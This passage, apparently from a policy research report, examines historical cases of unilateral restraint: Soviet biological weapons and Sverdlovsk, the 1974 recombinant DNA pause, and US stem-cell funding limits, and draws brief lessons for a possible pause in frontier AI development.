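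Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest in their book that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014, based on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, that it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, because false reports could have increased the output of one weapon without prompting the whole programme. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 contain no mention of the deception, but those papers were written at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission proves little. The timing is consistent with the deception having had some influence, because the false messages were arriving when Ovchinnikov was lobbying. The CIA's forbidden stock, by contrast, became public only in 1975, so it might have confirmed Soviet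 suspicions but can hardly have created them.

The new genetics is a better explanation. Western researchers were learning to splice genes, which led scientists to call a moratorium in 1974, and Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would never catch up. He had strong reasons to present this as a military threat. Nixon had stopped a weapons programme but not the underlying science, so Western universities went on producing ideas that the Soviet Union could copy. The Soviet Union also benefited from the old American programme. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet weapons research after 1972 had visible beginnings in American work from before 1969, some of which the Pentagon had carelessly published.

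The Soviet Union was also building up weapons whose development no country had paused. It hurried to develop new missiles because it thought the Americans were ahead. It matched American chemical weapons, although one of its senior planners considered such weapons secondary. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that "massive military programs" would continue while relations with the West improved. Some of the motive was unrelated to the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the intended target.

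Nixon's decision may have made the Soviet expansion harder for Smirnov to justify. Some of his colleagues thought biological weapons were useless, and Zilinskas suggests that the American withdrawal might have strengthened their case. If the United States had kept its programme, Smirnov's argument would have been much easier to make. The expansion would therefore probably have gone ahead in that case too, though nobody can be sure without the Soviet records.

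### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Meselson doubted the American explanation at first. He spent years trying to get permission to investigate.

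Meselson and his colleagues finally reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. The final count was 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

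The team then mapped where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had died, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five patients who neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected part of the city helped to fix the date. They had attended army reserve classes there, beginning on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the compound on 2 April and drifted south. They could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what had gone wrong.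 According to later accounts summarised by Infection Control Today, the cause was a faulty filter.

The secrecy probably led to more deaths. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, after at least 14 of the victims in Meselson and colleagues' table had died. Illness most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so if the compound's staff knew about the leak at once, a prompt warning would have given many victims time to take antibiotics before they fell ill. City officials later handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they also set up checkpoints to seize and burn uninspected meat.

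Secrecy explains the failed response better than it explains the leak. It may have contributed to the leak, since no outside inspector could object to a laboratory in the middle of a city, but no available evidence shows this directly. There is even less evidence of haste. The accident happened more than seven years after the decision to expand, and the Americans no longer had a biological weapons programme to compete with, although Soviet scientists had been told that they did.

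The Soviet Union had a generally poor safety record, as the Chernobyl reactor disaster showed in 1986, and its biological programme had killed people long before Nixon's decision. In 1937 the deputy director of a military institute near Moscow unknowingly caught plague in an experiment and travelled to the capital. He and two people he infected died. Health authorities quickly stopped the disease from spreading further, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a distant lake. By 1979 the Soviet Union had abandoned that caution, and about 5,000 people lived in apartment blocks inside Compound 19.

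The American programme was sometimes careless too. Wampler quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, one of Meselson's co-authors, who wrote that researchers blew infectious aerosols over vaccinated volunteers in Utah and dropped light bulbs filled with simulated agents in the New York subway. These tests caused nothing on the scale of Sverdlovsk, but they make it hard to say how careful the American programme would have been if it had continued.

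The treaty may have made the Soviet cover-up worse. Zilinskas reports that the biological programme was more highly classified than even the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. After 1975, admitting an accident at a weapons laboratory could also have meant admitting a treaty violation. The Soviet Union had hidden the programme since 1928 and might have lied about Sverdlovsk anyway, but the treaty gave it another reason to lie and provided no inspections that would have let other countries check its account.

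### What the expansion gained and what the pause cost

The Soviet Union easily overtook the United States, which was no longer competing, but it appears to have gained little by doing so. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 its stockpile still consisted of older types of agent, despite nearly two decades of work on genetics. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The weapons also could not deter anyone, because the Soviet government denied having them. Ovchinnikov's field did get the money he wanted, but a civilian programme could have provided it without breaking a treaty.

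The director of one of the main Soviet laboratories defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it.

The United States gave up a weapon that most of Nixon's advisers did not want. The more serious consequence was its exposure to a threat it did not understand. Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack, and Western governments learned the full size of the Soviet programme only after defections in 1989 and 1992. Nixon had kept defensive research partly to prevent technological surprise, but it did not prevent this one. Keeping an American arsenal, however, would not have revealed what Biopreparat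 was doing or protected anyone from infection. Inspections might have helped to uncover the Soviet work, and better vaccines and public health might have helped to protect people.

Western governments later tried to get inspections. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the treaty, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

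## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which other governments joined

Five years after Nixon renounced biological weapons, American biologists paused some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, and the countries best placed to overtake them paused too. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign genes whenever it divides, and may also make the proteins those genes encode, such as insulin.

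### From the Berg letter to the 1976 guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students hoped to grow the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After a worried colleague telephoned, Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way to splice DNA, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the dangers.

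In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists "throughout the world" to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked for care, but not a halt, with experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year, and conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

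The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries among those invited. On the last morning, the participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should continue with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed Berg's letter. Watson thought the proposed restrictions were too rigid, and Cohen refused to support a text he had not seen.

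The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. The least risky experiments needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, showers and filtered air. A few kinds of experiment stayed on hold, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs.

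Within a day, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, adopted these recommendations as interim rules. It issued its final guidelines in mid-1976, and NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar terms. The final guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. They applied to federally funded research, and companies followed them voluntarily.

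### Britain bans the same experiments

British officials had a recent reason to worry about laboratories. In February 1973 a technician caught smallpox while watching an experiment at a London research institute, and two people who visited a neighbouring patient in her hospital ward died. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, describes Britain's quick reaction to the Berg letter. In July 1974 the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's molecular biology, sent its laboratory directors confidential letters that effectively banned every experiment Berg's group had questioned. That month the government's research advisers also announced a working party under Lord Ashby.

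Ashby's report, published in January 1975 just before Asilomar, recommended that the moratorium be "no more than a pause". According to Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament, the education secretary told MPs that the working party wanted the research to continue because the techniques had great benefits. British scientists were growing impatient too, and at a meeting in Oxford in July 1975 some reportedly admitted that they or others had already started work. A month later the government still asked researchers to hold off on the most hazardous experiments until a second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, had written a code of practice.

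The Williams report of August 1976 generally called for stricter physical containment than the American guidelines, but it did not ban any experiment outright. It led to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), in which scientists, trade unionists, managers and members of the public assessed each proposed experiment. From August 1978 the law required every laboratory, including those run by companies, to notify GMAG of its plans, whereas the American rules did not bind company laboratories.

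The British drug companies' trade association complained that having to disclose the companies' plans put British workers at a "grave disadvantage", and GMAG worried that multinational firms would take their research abroad. In response, GMAG let companies withhold commercial details from members with conflicting interests, but it still assessed the safety of the companies' experiments.

### Continental Europe and Japan

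France's national research centre awarded the biologist Philippe Kourilsky a grant in 1974 but advised against using it for the recombinant DNA part of his project. Kourilsky and about ten colleagues who hoped to do similar work then asked the government to set up controls, and it soon had a committee reviewing experiments. West Germany adopted its own guidelines in February 1978, after four drafts.

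The Dutch government followed the American pause and went further. It was so cautious that for some years scientists in the Netherlands did nearly all their recombinant DNA work in foreign laboratories or with material prepared elsewhere. This is the clearest example in Russell's survey of restrictions pushing work abroad.

Japan held back despite its interest in recombinant DNA research. A committee of Japan's Science Council recommended that no government agency fund the research until a steering committee had ruled on its safety. In a poll by a Mitsubishi research institute after Asilomar, 80 percent of respondents found Berg's appeal acceptable. By 1980, Japan had 35 laboratories working with recombinant DNA, the third-highest number in the world.

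Russell covers more than thirty countries and describes no government that openly funded the work in order to gain from the pause. Most of the public money in the survey went towards safety. Canada's medical research council, for example, took responsibility for providing the equipment its guidelines required. European governments also paid for a P4 laboratory in Heidelberg, which twelve European scientists had requested in June 1974, before the Berg letter appeared in print. The scientists wanted to use the new techniques as well as contain them, so this investment was not only for safety. But Britain opposed building the laboratory and offered other Europeans the use of its own, which suggests it was not trying to pull ahead.

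Russell studied safety rules rather than research budgets, and so could have missed a modest rise in some country's grants. The Soviet Union sent delegates to Asilomar and later made its own guidelines legally binding. It was also secretly using the same science for weapons, but it had decided to do so before the pause.

### The insulin race

A few scientists did move, but only after the voluntary pause had ended, and mostly to avoid the guidelines that replaced it. Several laboratories were competing to make bacteria produce human insulin, at a time when diabetics used insulin from animals.

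Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports that the city council rescinded it in early 1977 after a rancorous debate. According to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978), Walter Gilbert's insulin team at Harvard worked for about a year in MIT's P3 laboratory because Harvard had not finished its own.

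Gilbert's team had made bacteria produce rat insulin by mid-1978. Working with human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and hardly any existed outside military research centres. In August the team flew to Porton Down, Britain's germ-warfare establishment, with what Gilbert later called a laboratory in a kit. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, wrote that only Britain's "less stringent regulations" made the experiment possible. But in an interview on the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert described changing all his clothes, showering on the way in and out, and having gas masks ready in case the alarm went off. His account is more convincing, because Britain's top containment category was equivalent to P4. The team went abroad because P4 laboratories were hard to find at home, and it worked under stricter containment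 there than at Harvard. The experiment failed after a month because stray rat DNA had contaminated a tube.

Axel Ullrich of the University of California, San Francisco, is a better example of leakage. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, recounts that the American drug company Eli Lilly sent Ullrich to one of its sites in France, where the containment rules were slightly laxer. Contamination during the journey helped ruin that attempt too. Nothing in Stern's account suggests that the French government encouraged the trip.

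Genentech, a new California company that Boyer had co-founded, won the race in 1978 without leaving the state. Its researchers built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The American guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, so they could work in a leased warehouse while their competitors looked for P4 laboratories. The restrictions had moved the most valuable research to a related technique rather than abroad. That technique had improved greatly during the pause. In early 1976 an MIT group announced an artificial gene that had taken 24 researchers nine years, and Genentech's partners soon cut the time for such work to weeks. NIH had refused to fund the partners' first project, so private investors paid for it.

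Competition between American labs did lead to some carelessness. In early 1977, while his San Francisco lab was racing Harvard, Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan thinks the breach was inadvertent at first, and notes that Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and started again with a certified carrier that was less safe. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

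### Why rivals held back, and whether they would with AI

Scientists in the rival countries had helped to design the pause. Most molecular biologists worked in the United States, but NIH had also funded leading French laboratories, and researchers constantly crossed the Atlantic. Sydney Brenner, of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, sat on the committee that organised Asilomar and on Ashby's working party. British officials were considering their response before the Berg letter came out, because members of Berg's group had been discussing the letter with colleagues abroad for months. As a result, those advising governments on whether to join often already supported the pause. The research councils could also refuse grants to anyone who did not comply.

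Frontier AI has much less of this shared leadership. American and Chinese researchers read one another's papers, but private companies pay for much of the work and can ignore a research council. The US government restricts the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy and does not fund them as it once funded French laboratories.

Recombinant DNA also offered little profit in 1974. The Asilomar statement noted that the techniques had no practical application yet, and as late as 1977 the president of Cetus, an early biotechnology company, thought engineered insulin was at least five years away. A government that ignored the pause would have gained some scientific prestige and offended the scientists whose help it needed. Frontier AI already brings in large revenues, and the American and Chinese governments both regard it as a source of national power, so a rival has far more to gain by continuing.

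Fear of accidents was also easier to share then. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs, and they and their neighbours would probably have been the first victims of a leak, so a country that rushed ahead would have endangered itself first. Lawyers at Asilomar also warned the scientists about lawsuits and outside regulation, and according to Fredrickson this made them more determined to agree on their own rules. People in both the United States and China worry about AI accidents, but governments that fear losing the race more than they fear the technology will not respond as the biologists did. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, both states pause only when both fear a catastrophe enough.

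A government can choose to meet the remaining condition, which is that the pause has clear limits. Berg's group named the experiments to avoid and promised a meeting within months, so joining did not commit anyone to giving up the work indefinitely. An AI pause could have equally clear limits. A fixed end date might make it easier for a rival to join, and would limit how far ahead a rival that refused could get.

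### Was the pause too short and cheap to test anyone?

The voluntary pause lasted only seven months and covered only two types of experiment. A government could hardly have set up a grant programme in that time, let alone built a laboratory, so the lack of opportunistic investment proves very little. Cook-Deegan similarly compares the scientists' restraint to "a few laps under the caution flag" in a motor race, and doubts that they would have accepted a permanent speed limit.

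The restrictions continued after Asilomar. Stern describes a two-year moratorium lasting until the 1976 guidelines, and NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. For more than four years, a government could have offered visibly frustrated American scientists lighter rules and well-equipped laboratories. Britain and the Netherlands instead adopted stricter rules. This is better evidence of restraint than the seven months alone. But by 1976 most of the likely rivals had committed themselves to rules of their own, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a government that had refused to join from the start would have acted. Also, because Genentech's method was exempt, the American restrictions never blocked the quickest way to make the most valuable product.

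Restraint also became harder to maintain as profits came closer. The breach in San Francisco, Ullrich's trip to France and the British drug companies' complaints all date from 1977 or later. Countries then loosened their rules roughly together. Sweden had planned to use the British guidelines, but by 1980 it had switched to the American ones, which were by then less strict. This loosening was not necessarily careless, because a few years of experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Governments therefore never had to decide whether to give up a profitable industry to avoid a serious danger.

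## US limits on stem-cell funding, 2001 to 2009

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and the limits stayed in place until March 2009, far longer than the recombinant DNA pause lasted. Britain, Singapore and several other countries with good laboratories did not adopt similar limits, and some of them tried to hire American scientists. Researchers have since counted thousands of papers to find out how American stem-cell science fared, so this case offers quantitative evidence as well as documents.

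### What the policy stopped

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos about five days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to replace cells that patients lose to diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells and kept them growing as a "line", a stock of cells that renews itself indefinitely. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, and many Americans did not want their taxes to pay for that.

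The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) set out a compromise under which federal money could pay for research on the more than 60 stem-cell lines that, by the administration's count, already existed. It could not pay for work on lines from newly destroyed embryos, or for creating or cloning embryos. Companies, private donors and state governments could still fund all of this work.

The 2001 policy expanded federal funding in one respect. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the Clinton administration had invited applications for human embryonic stem cell research but never made a grant. Federal spending on this research reached about $24 million in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. Since 1995 Congress had barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, so federal grants could not have paid for deriving new lines even without the 2001 policy.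 In 2001 scientists mainly lost the hope of federal grants to study new lines that others had derived.

That loss mattered because the older lines were poor. *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005) reports that only 22 of the 78 lines eligible for federal money by 2005 were good enough to distribute. The approved lines grew on mouse cells, which might in theory have passed animal viruses to patients. Scientists who studied newer lines with private money and older ones with federal money also had to run separate laboratories.

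### Who tried to take advantage

Britain began recruiting stem-cell researchers from the US before Bush announced his decision. In April 2001 his administration suspended funding while it reviewed the policy, and that month Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, had to stop deriving new stem-cell lines on campus, even though private money paid for the work. In July Pedersen announced he was moving to Cambridge, England. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reports that Britain's Medical Research Council fast-tracked a grant for him under a scheme that offered leading researchers from abroad up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. The council had already brought another stem-cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford, and several more had approached it.

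This was a very small opportunistic investment. The council hurried to hire a scientist who was available because of American policy, but it used an existing recruitment scheme. The House of Lords had agreed in January 2001 to let scientists clone embryos for research, so Britain's liberal rules were not a response to Bush either.

Singapore spent much more and was open about its motives. Philip Yeo, who led its recruitment, said in Time's *Stem Cell Central* that he told American scientists, "Come to Singapore and finish your work." They would work at Biopolis, a new research campus that cost S$500 million (about US$300 million).

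But Singapore had planned Biopolis before Bush acted. The government launched its biomedical programme in June 2000 (Beh 2004, *Singapore*), and the campus's developer was appointed that September, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Construction began in December 2001, four months after Bush's announcement. At the groundbreaking, the trade and industry minister talked about Singapore's steepest economic decline since independence and its need for new industries, but did not mention stem cells or American policy (*Speech by George Yeo, Minister for Trade & Industry*). The Singapore Stem Cell Consortium is a better candidate for opportunistic investment. The government launched it in late 2005 with $45 million over three years and Pedersen as its chair.

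Money and new laboratories seem to have attracted scientists to Singapore more than its liberal stem-cell rules did, though the rules were a good selling point for Yeo. The American press tended to describe the recruits as refugees from Bush's policy. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers*, a summary of a 2006 New York Times article, gives the married cancer researchers Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins as an example. But Copeland told VUMC News that he left the US National Cancer Institute because of worsening bureaucracy and midyear budget cuts. Two other prominent recruits, Alan Colman and David Lane, came from Britain, where the rules were just as liberal as Singapore's.

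South Korea concentrated its support on one cloning researcher, Hwang Woo-suk. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korea faces blow to stem-cell prowess* puts his government grants at $27 million in 2005, plus $3 million a year for five years. China's stem-cell spending is hard to separate from the rapid growth of its total research spending, which was about $30 billion in 2005 and which the government planned to raise to $112 billion by 2020. Furman and colleagues judge that other countries' funding for embryonic stem cells was far below even the limited sums available in the United States.

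By far the largest response came from California. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which provided $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years and allowed grantees to derive new stem-cell lines. This averaged $300 million a year, compared with $15 million a year for Singapore's consortium and $24 million in federal grants in 2005. Connecticut then approved $100 million and New Jersey $150 million. Politicians in these states worried more about losing their scientists to California than to Asia.

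Austin Smith, who ran a stem-cell institute in Edinburgh, told Russo there had been "a little bit of complacency in Europe because of the Bush decree." California's money alarmed him, and he said European institutions now had to "get their act together" or lose their best people. This is one person's impression, but it fits Gan's model, in which a competitor that is surer of winning has less reason to hurry.

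The best evidence that people abroad saw an opportunity comes from interviews Dominique McMahon conducted for a doctoral thesis with people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) quotes McMahon's finding that several interviewees in each country considered the field strategic to enter because some countries, particularly the United States, were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cells. Interviewees in all three countries saw the controversy elsewhere as "a real chance to make a difference".

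The motive was therefore real, but McMahon's interviewees were explaining the field's appeal some years later, and their answers cannot be used to estimate how much money any government added for that reason. An opening was also not enough by itself. McMahon and Thorsteinsdóttir (2013), in *Pursuing endogenous high-tech innovation in developing countries*, argue that reverse engineering, the usual route for firms in poorer countries, does not describe innovation in a field this new, where there was little finished work to copy.

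### How far American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate what American scientists would have published without the policy, comparing stem-cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American laboratories pioneered both fields in 1998, and both spread abroad at similar rates until 2001, but no government restricted RNA interference.

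They counted how often each year American and foreign authors cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. Later work in a field nearly always cites its founding papers, so citations are a rough measure of how much research follows.

Suppose that after 2001 foreign citations to the stem-cell papers triple, while American citations grow only 1.5 times. American research has grown half as much as foreign research. But in RNA interference, foreign citations also triple and American ones grow 2.4 times, which is 0.8 times as much. The estimated effect is the first ratio divided by the second:

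0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, a shortfall of 37.5 percent.

Without the comparison field, the shortfall would look like 50 percent, because science was spreading to other countries anyway.

Furman and colleagues estimated that American research was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall shrank from 59 percent in 2002–2003 to 29 percent in 2004–2007, and by 2007 American output was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output.

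The recovery began before much state money had arrived. New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so only in December 2005. Only the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dipped in 2001, but the limits had no visible effect on it after that.

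American stem-cell output fell 51 percent below expectation in 2001. Papers usually take six months to a year to appear, so a decision in August can't explain most of that drop. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists before any policy existed. The threat of a limit may therefore reduce a country's research even if the eventual limit is mild.

A shortfall relative to foreigners could mean that Americans did less or that foreigners did more. In the regression, foreign citations to the stem-cell papers did not grow significantly faster than foreign citations to the RNA interference papers, which suggests that American laboratories did less rather than that foreign ones did more. But RNA interference research was growing rapidly at the time, so this comparison could have missed a modest increase in foreign stem-cell research.

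### Why the studies disagree

Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on the total. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010 and recorded the countries where their authors worked. The United States had a 34 percent share, and Britain came second with 8 percent. The American share was also 34 percent for RNA interference papers and was 29 percent for other stem-cell papers.

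Older studies disagreed too. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) searched for papers by keyword and found that the American share had been falling since 2001. Levine (2008) found that the United States was underperforming. Americans published 36 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 46 percent of those in molecular biology and 47 percent of those on RNA interference, according to a summary of the results in the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) found no decline in the American share, which was 41.2 percent in 2002–2006 and 41.6 percent in 2007–2011.

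The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Owen-Smith and McCormick studied papers only up to 2004, when the recovery had barely started. Vakili and colleagues covered a longer period, but only 42 of their papers, about 2 percent of the sample, appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. An average over the whole period would therefore hardly reflect even a severe early loss.

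The studies also count different kinds of papers. Löser and colleagues inspected papers by hand and kept only original experiments that used the cells. Other researchers counted any article that cited Thomson's 1998 paper. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, relay Löser's explanation that American performance appears to decline when researchers count citing articles but hold steady when they count only experiments.

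Löser and colleagues compare the American share of stem-cell research with its own past level, but a steady 41 percent does not show whether the share would have been higher without the funding limits. They object that RNA interference is a poor comparison because it requires no rare cells or unusual skills. That criticism is fair, but it does not establish the direction of the bias. An easy technique may spread abroad faster, in which case the expected American share of stem-cell research should have been higher than this comparison implies, and the true loss larger.

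Most of these results are consistent with each other if the policy slowed American scientists for two or three years while the field was tiny, and they then mostly caught up as it grew. However, Furman and colleagues find a gap in 2004–2007 that Vakili and colleagues do not, perhaps because counting citations to older papers misses new lines of work.

### Which countries gained

If rival countries had exploited the American limits, they should have done better in embryonic stem-cell research than in similar fields that the United States had not limited. The national shares reported by Vakili and colleagues provide a simple way to check this.

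| Country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Britain | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| China | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| South Korea | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Israel | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Sweden | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |

China's share was about half as large in embryonic stem cells as in the unrestricted fields. Chinese science as a whole did not move heavily into embryonic stem-cell research, whatever McMahon's interviewees hoped. Luo and Matthews (2013), in *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, found that Chinese authors contributed to 0.41 percent of stem-cell papers in top journals in 2000 and 4.61 percent in 2010. However, those papers cover all kinds of stem cells, most of which Bush had not restricted.

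South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Sweden specialised in embryonic stem cells. Some of this specialisation predated the American policy. Israeli scientists were corresponding authors on four of the 16 founding papers that Furman and colleagues used, and Ariff Bongso had isolated embryonic stem cells in Singapore in 1994. The shares cover the whole period, so they combine this head start with later gains.

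Rival countries appeared to gain most in the research most closely tied to the restriction. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers by subject and found that the American share of research on deriving new lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 percent in 2002–2005. The Chinese and British shares each rose by 16.7 percentage points, and South Korea's by 8.3. Over the same years the American share of research on turning stem cells into specialised tissue rose from 25 to 31.6 percent.

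This looks like leakage, but the evidence is weak. Only 94 of the 993 papers concerned derivation, so a few papers could move a country's share by several percentage points. Israel's share also fell, from 37.5 to 19.4 percent, without any American-style limit, which suggests that early leaders would have lost share anyway as other countries entered the field. Congress had already barred federal money for derivation in 1995, so Bush's policy could reduce derivation only indirectly, by making new lines useless to federally funded laboratories. The American share for all of 1998–2008 was 24 percent, so it must have recovered strongly after 2005.

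### Care taken abroad

The countries that continued the research were generally careful. According to Russo, British scientists needed approval from a hospital ethics board and then a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which examined the science and the consent of donors. The authority inspected laboratories every year to check that they could account for each embryo. In Singapore, researchers who wanted to derive new lines had to apply to a hospital review board, the health ministry and a national bioethics council. Anyone who tried to clone a baby faced ten years in prison. Both countries had set these rules in public, and scientists generally liked knowing what was allowed.

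American oversight became less consistent. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute notes that the National Institutes of Health normally attaches a common set of rules to its grants. As research moved to private and state money, less of it came under those rules, and each state wrote its own. A British laboratory may well have been supervised more closely than a privately funded American one.

In China, the most worrying practices were in clinics. A study by McMahon and three colleagues at the University of Toronto found that Chinese clinics were selling stem-cell treatments to patients from around the world without clinical trials or published research to support them (reported in Scrip, 2010). The clinics wanted paying patients, and there is no sign that they were trying to overtake American science.

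The worst failure was in South Korea. In 2004 Hwang announced in the journal *Science* that his team had cloned a human embryo and derived stem cells from it. In 2005 he announced eleven more lines, matched to individual patients. Journalists began to ask where the eggs had come from, and *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* reports that a doctoral student and another woman on his team had supplied some of them. Junior researchers are hardly free to refuse such a request. An inquiry by Seoul National University then found that Hwang had fabricated his results. He had also claimed to use 185 eggs, but according to *Patterns of globalized reproduction* his laboratory's records showed at least 273.

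State backing probably made this worse. The government had promoted biotechnology as the main source of future economic growth since the late 1990s, and one of Hwang's co-authors was the president's science adviser. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Lesson in South Korea* (2006) carries a news report in which experts on science regulation blame the country for treating cloning like cars and computer chips, industries in which it had picked targets and demanded quick results. The historian Choi Jang-jip accused the government of advertising Hwang's work as a national achievement without monitoring it. National pride also protected Hwang. *How Could a Scientist Become a National Celebrity?* (2020) describes how he answered criticism with nationalist rhetoric until much of the public grew sceptical.

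None of this proves that the government caused the fraud. Scientists also fabricate data without state sponsors, and *Science*, an American journal, published both papers. Korea's own checks worked, though late. Korean journalists and a Korean university exposed Hwang within about eight months of the second paper.

The American policy contributed even less. Korea's biotechnology drive began before it, and federal money for cloning human embryos had been off limits since 1995, so Bush's limits did not create that opportunity for Korea. Rivalry may have mainly affected the Americans. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, American scientists worried publicly that Bush's limits had put them behind Korea. Korea's lead did not exist, and neither did the Soviet missile lead that had worried the US Air Force.

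### Why no rival overtook

The United States started with more stem-cell scientists than any other country, and most of them could continue their research. They could use the approved lines, find private donors, move to a state that funded the work or collaborate with a foreign partner. Almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a co-author abroad. Vakili and colleagues find that American scientists in this field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Some American research therefore continued through foreign laboratories, and papers that count towards a rival's total often also count towards the American total.

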